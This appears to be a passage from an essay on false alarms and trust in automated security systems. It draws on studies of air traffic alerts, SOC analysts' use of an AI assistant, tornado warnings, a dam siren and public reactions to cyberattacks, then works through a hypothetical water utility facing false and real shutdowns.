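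False alarms don't always lead professionals to ignore true ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts from American air traffic control in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). About 45% of the alerts were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the alert. To be in a similar position, a water operator would need to be able to read the chlorine level independently rather than see only an AI's score of 0.93.

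*It is Not Yet Another Tool* provides some direct evidence from security work. It compared an AI assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts at a university SOC finally filed on 108 tickets in 2026. The analysts used at least part of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. They never recommended stronger action than the assistant had. They accepted its evidence but kept the decision for themselves, which is neither disuse nor blind trust.

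Analysts' use of the assistant seems to have depended more on how easily they could check its work than on its accuracy. They made little use of it until it began attaching screenshots of the pages its evidence came from, although its analysis was no better afterwards. However, only three tickets predate the change, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108. The assistant could also only look up information, and an analyst who disagreed with its recommendation could delete it from the report. Operators have no such chance to reject a decision when software has already shut off the water.

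*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC in which an assistant earned more authority in stages. At first people reviewed every alert, and by the end the assistant could isolate computers on its own under set rules. This approach is sensible, but the fourth step of the 2019 argument still applies, because a clean record in a simulation is little evidence of how the assistant would handle an attacker who waits for the last stage. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations.

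Measures that stop operators from ignoring automated systems can make them complacent. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes software that handles more alerts automatically when its operator is overloaded, so that the operator stops ignoring the display. Because this could teach people to approve everything, the software records each alert it hides and regularly makes the operator review a sample. The design's central assumption, that data about operators' surroundings can predict when their reviews will get worse, is still a hypothesis.

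### Tornado warnings and a dam siren

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good test of whether people stop responding to warnings that are often wrong. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. They did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so complacency is an inference from the casualty counts.

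For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 storms, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet about 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, when the official ratio was above half in most places. If false alarms did change people's behaviour, it probably wasn't because people were counting them. Only about 11% of the households on the call lists took part.

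A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. So the evidence for a false-alarm effect is mixed even for tornadoes.

Unlike a tornado warning, a water shutdown takes effect whether or not residents cooperate. Their trust still affects whether they follow the instructions that come with it, such as not drinking the water left in the pipes, and whether they tolerate the software at all. A false shutdown also disrupts their lives far more than a false tornado warning, which may send them to a basement for a few minutes.

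Carnation, Washington, offers a closer comparison. Nautilus reports that the town's roughly 2,000 residents live below a dam run by Seattle's water utility but receive none of the water. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off sirens and a message that the dam had failed. The sirens sounded for more than 40 minutes, and seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but a centre for older people said the experience had left it better prepared.

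The case shows the limits of an apology. In September 2023, after six false alarms, the utility's chief executive told residents that "clearly we have failed". The new system was too quiet at first, and then it raised another false alarm. The case involved no AI or security software, and a few interviews can't show how the whole town would react to a real flood.

### Confidence in government after an attack

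*The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that a group of political scientists has run dozens of experiments on the political effects of cyberattacks, with about 10,000 people in the United States, England, Israel and Germany. One of their studies followed a real attack in September 2020, when ransomware disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. About three weeks later, Gomez and Shandler surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state and compared those who knew about the attack with similar people who didn't. Those who knew were less confident that the government could prevent future cyberattacks, by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

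This drop of 0.2 points is small, and a single survey can't show that it lasted, though the group's summary calls it "precipitous and enduring". It also isn't clear that the drop was a harm, because the hospital's systems did fail and people may have learned something true about how well the state protects hospitals.

Angrier people were more confident in the government, while people who felt more dread were less confident, and dread had the stronger effect. Gomez and Shandler suggest that governments may therefore want to encourage anger, but that might raise confidence without making hospitals any safer, and governments would not deserve the added trust. Their better suggestion is to give the public more information, because people who knew the details of the attack felt less dread. This is a correlation, though, and people who follow the news closely may be calmer for other reasons.

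In a randomised experiment, Snider, Zandani and colleagues showed simulated television reports to 1,022 Israelis (*Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies*, 2021). Those who saw a deadly cyberattack on infrastructure tended to support requiring the government to alert citizens to attacks. Those who saw a non-lethal one leaned more towards government oversight of cybersecurity.

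All of this research concerns attacks. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how the public reacts when security software wrongly cuts off an essential service. With no attacker to blame, people would probably be angry at the utility, so a false shutdown is unlikely to raise their confidence. Single incidents are also a poor guide to the effects of repeated ones. Georgia Tech has announced a project in which Shandler will expose several thousand people to a series of simulated cyberattacks to see how the effects build up.

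### Three shutdowns at the waterworks

Suppose the utility's software shuts off the town's water three times in a year because it suspects tampering with the chlorine. Each time, the utility tells residents not to drink the water left in the pipes. The first two shutdowns are mistakes, both caused by repairs missing from the maintenance schedule. The third responds to a real attack.

The manager on duty can overrule the software. If staying closed needlessly does 3 units of harm and reopening during an attack does 7, the threshold rule keeps the works closed when the probability of an attack exceeds 30%. A manager with nothing to go on except the software's record could estimate this probability with Laplace's rule of succession:

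(justified shutdowns so far + 1) / (all shutdowns so far + 2).

The estimate is 1/2 at the first shutdown, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. So the manager keeps the works closed the first two times while staff investigate. At the third shutdown, the manager reasonably distrusts the system and reopens the works during the real attack, with disastrous results.

If engineers connected the contractors' work orders to the software after the second mistake, the two false shutdowns are much weaker evidence about the third shutdown, because the repair addressed their cause. The manager's estimate should then be between 25% and 50%, depending on how good the repair is, and the works should stay closed if it is above 30%. The manager can also check for a work order, and in this case there isn't one.

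| Shutdown | If the utility says little | If it discloses, repairs and pays |
|---|---|---|
| First, false | Staff start to doubt the software. Residents hear rumours of a leak or a poisoning | Residents learn the same day that software closed the works, perhaps wrongly |
| Second, false | Staff ask to switch off automatic closure. More residents drink the water despite the message | The utility suspends automatic closure until engineers fix the cause, and pays every household |
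| Third, real | The manager reopens the works, and few residents heed the message | The manager finds no work order and keeps the works closed. More residents heed the message |

If the town has 80,000 households and only 40% follow the third message, 48,000 households may drink over-chlorinated water. If openness keeps the share who follow it at 70%, that number falls to 24,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much openness would help.

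Disclosure has to be quick to be of much use. Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to correct a false missile alert in January 2018, and in the meantime people phoned their families to say goodbye. A utility can't always find the cause of a shutdown in that time, and Cloudflare's first guess about its own outage was wrong. But the utility can still say that software made the decision, that staff are checking it, and when it will give its next update.

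An explanation lets residents judge whether the mistake was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a justified warning that didn't come true and 35% described an unjustified warning, so many people already make this distinction. The utility might fairly call its first shutdown justified, but not its second, because by then it knew that repairs could be missing from the schedule.

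Compensation repays residents for what they lost, whether or not they trust the utility afterwards. At £20 a household, a shutdown would cost the utility £1.6 million, which gives it a good reason to fix the schedule after the first mistake. It should pay the same for justified shutdowns, since otherwise it could save money by calling a false alarm an attack. It would also have to be liable for sending out unsafe water, or the payments would encourage managers to reopen too soon.

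The third shutdown could create the opposite problem. Residents who hear that the software saved them from poisoning may trust it completely, and the manager may not check for a work order at the fourth shutdown. By the same rule, one justified shutdown in three raises the estimate only to 2/5. The utility should therefore mention the two mistakes when it announces the success, even though no one is likely to ask about them that day.
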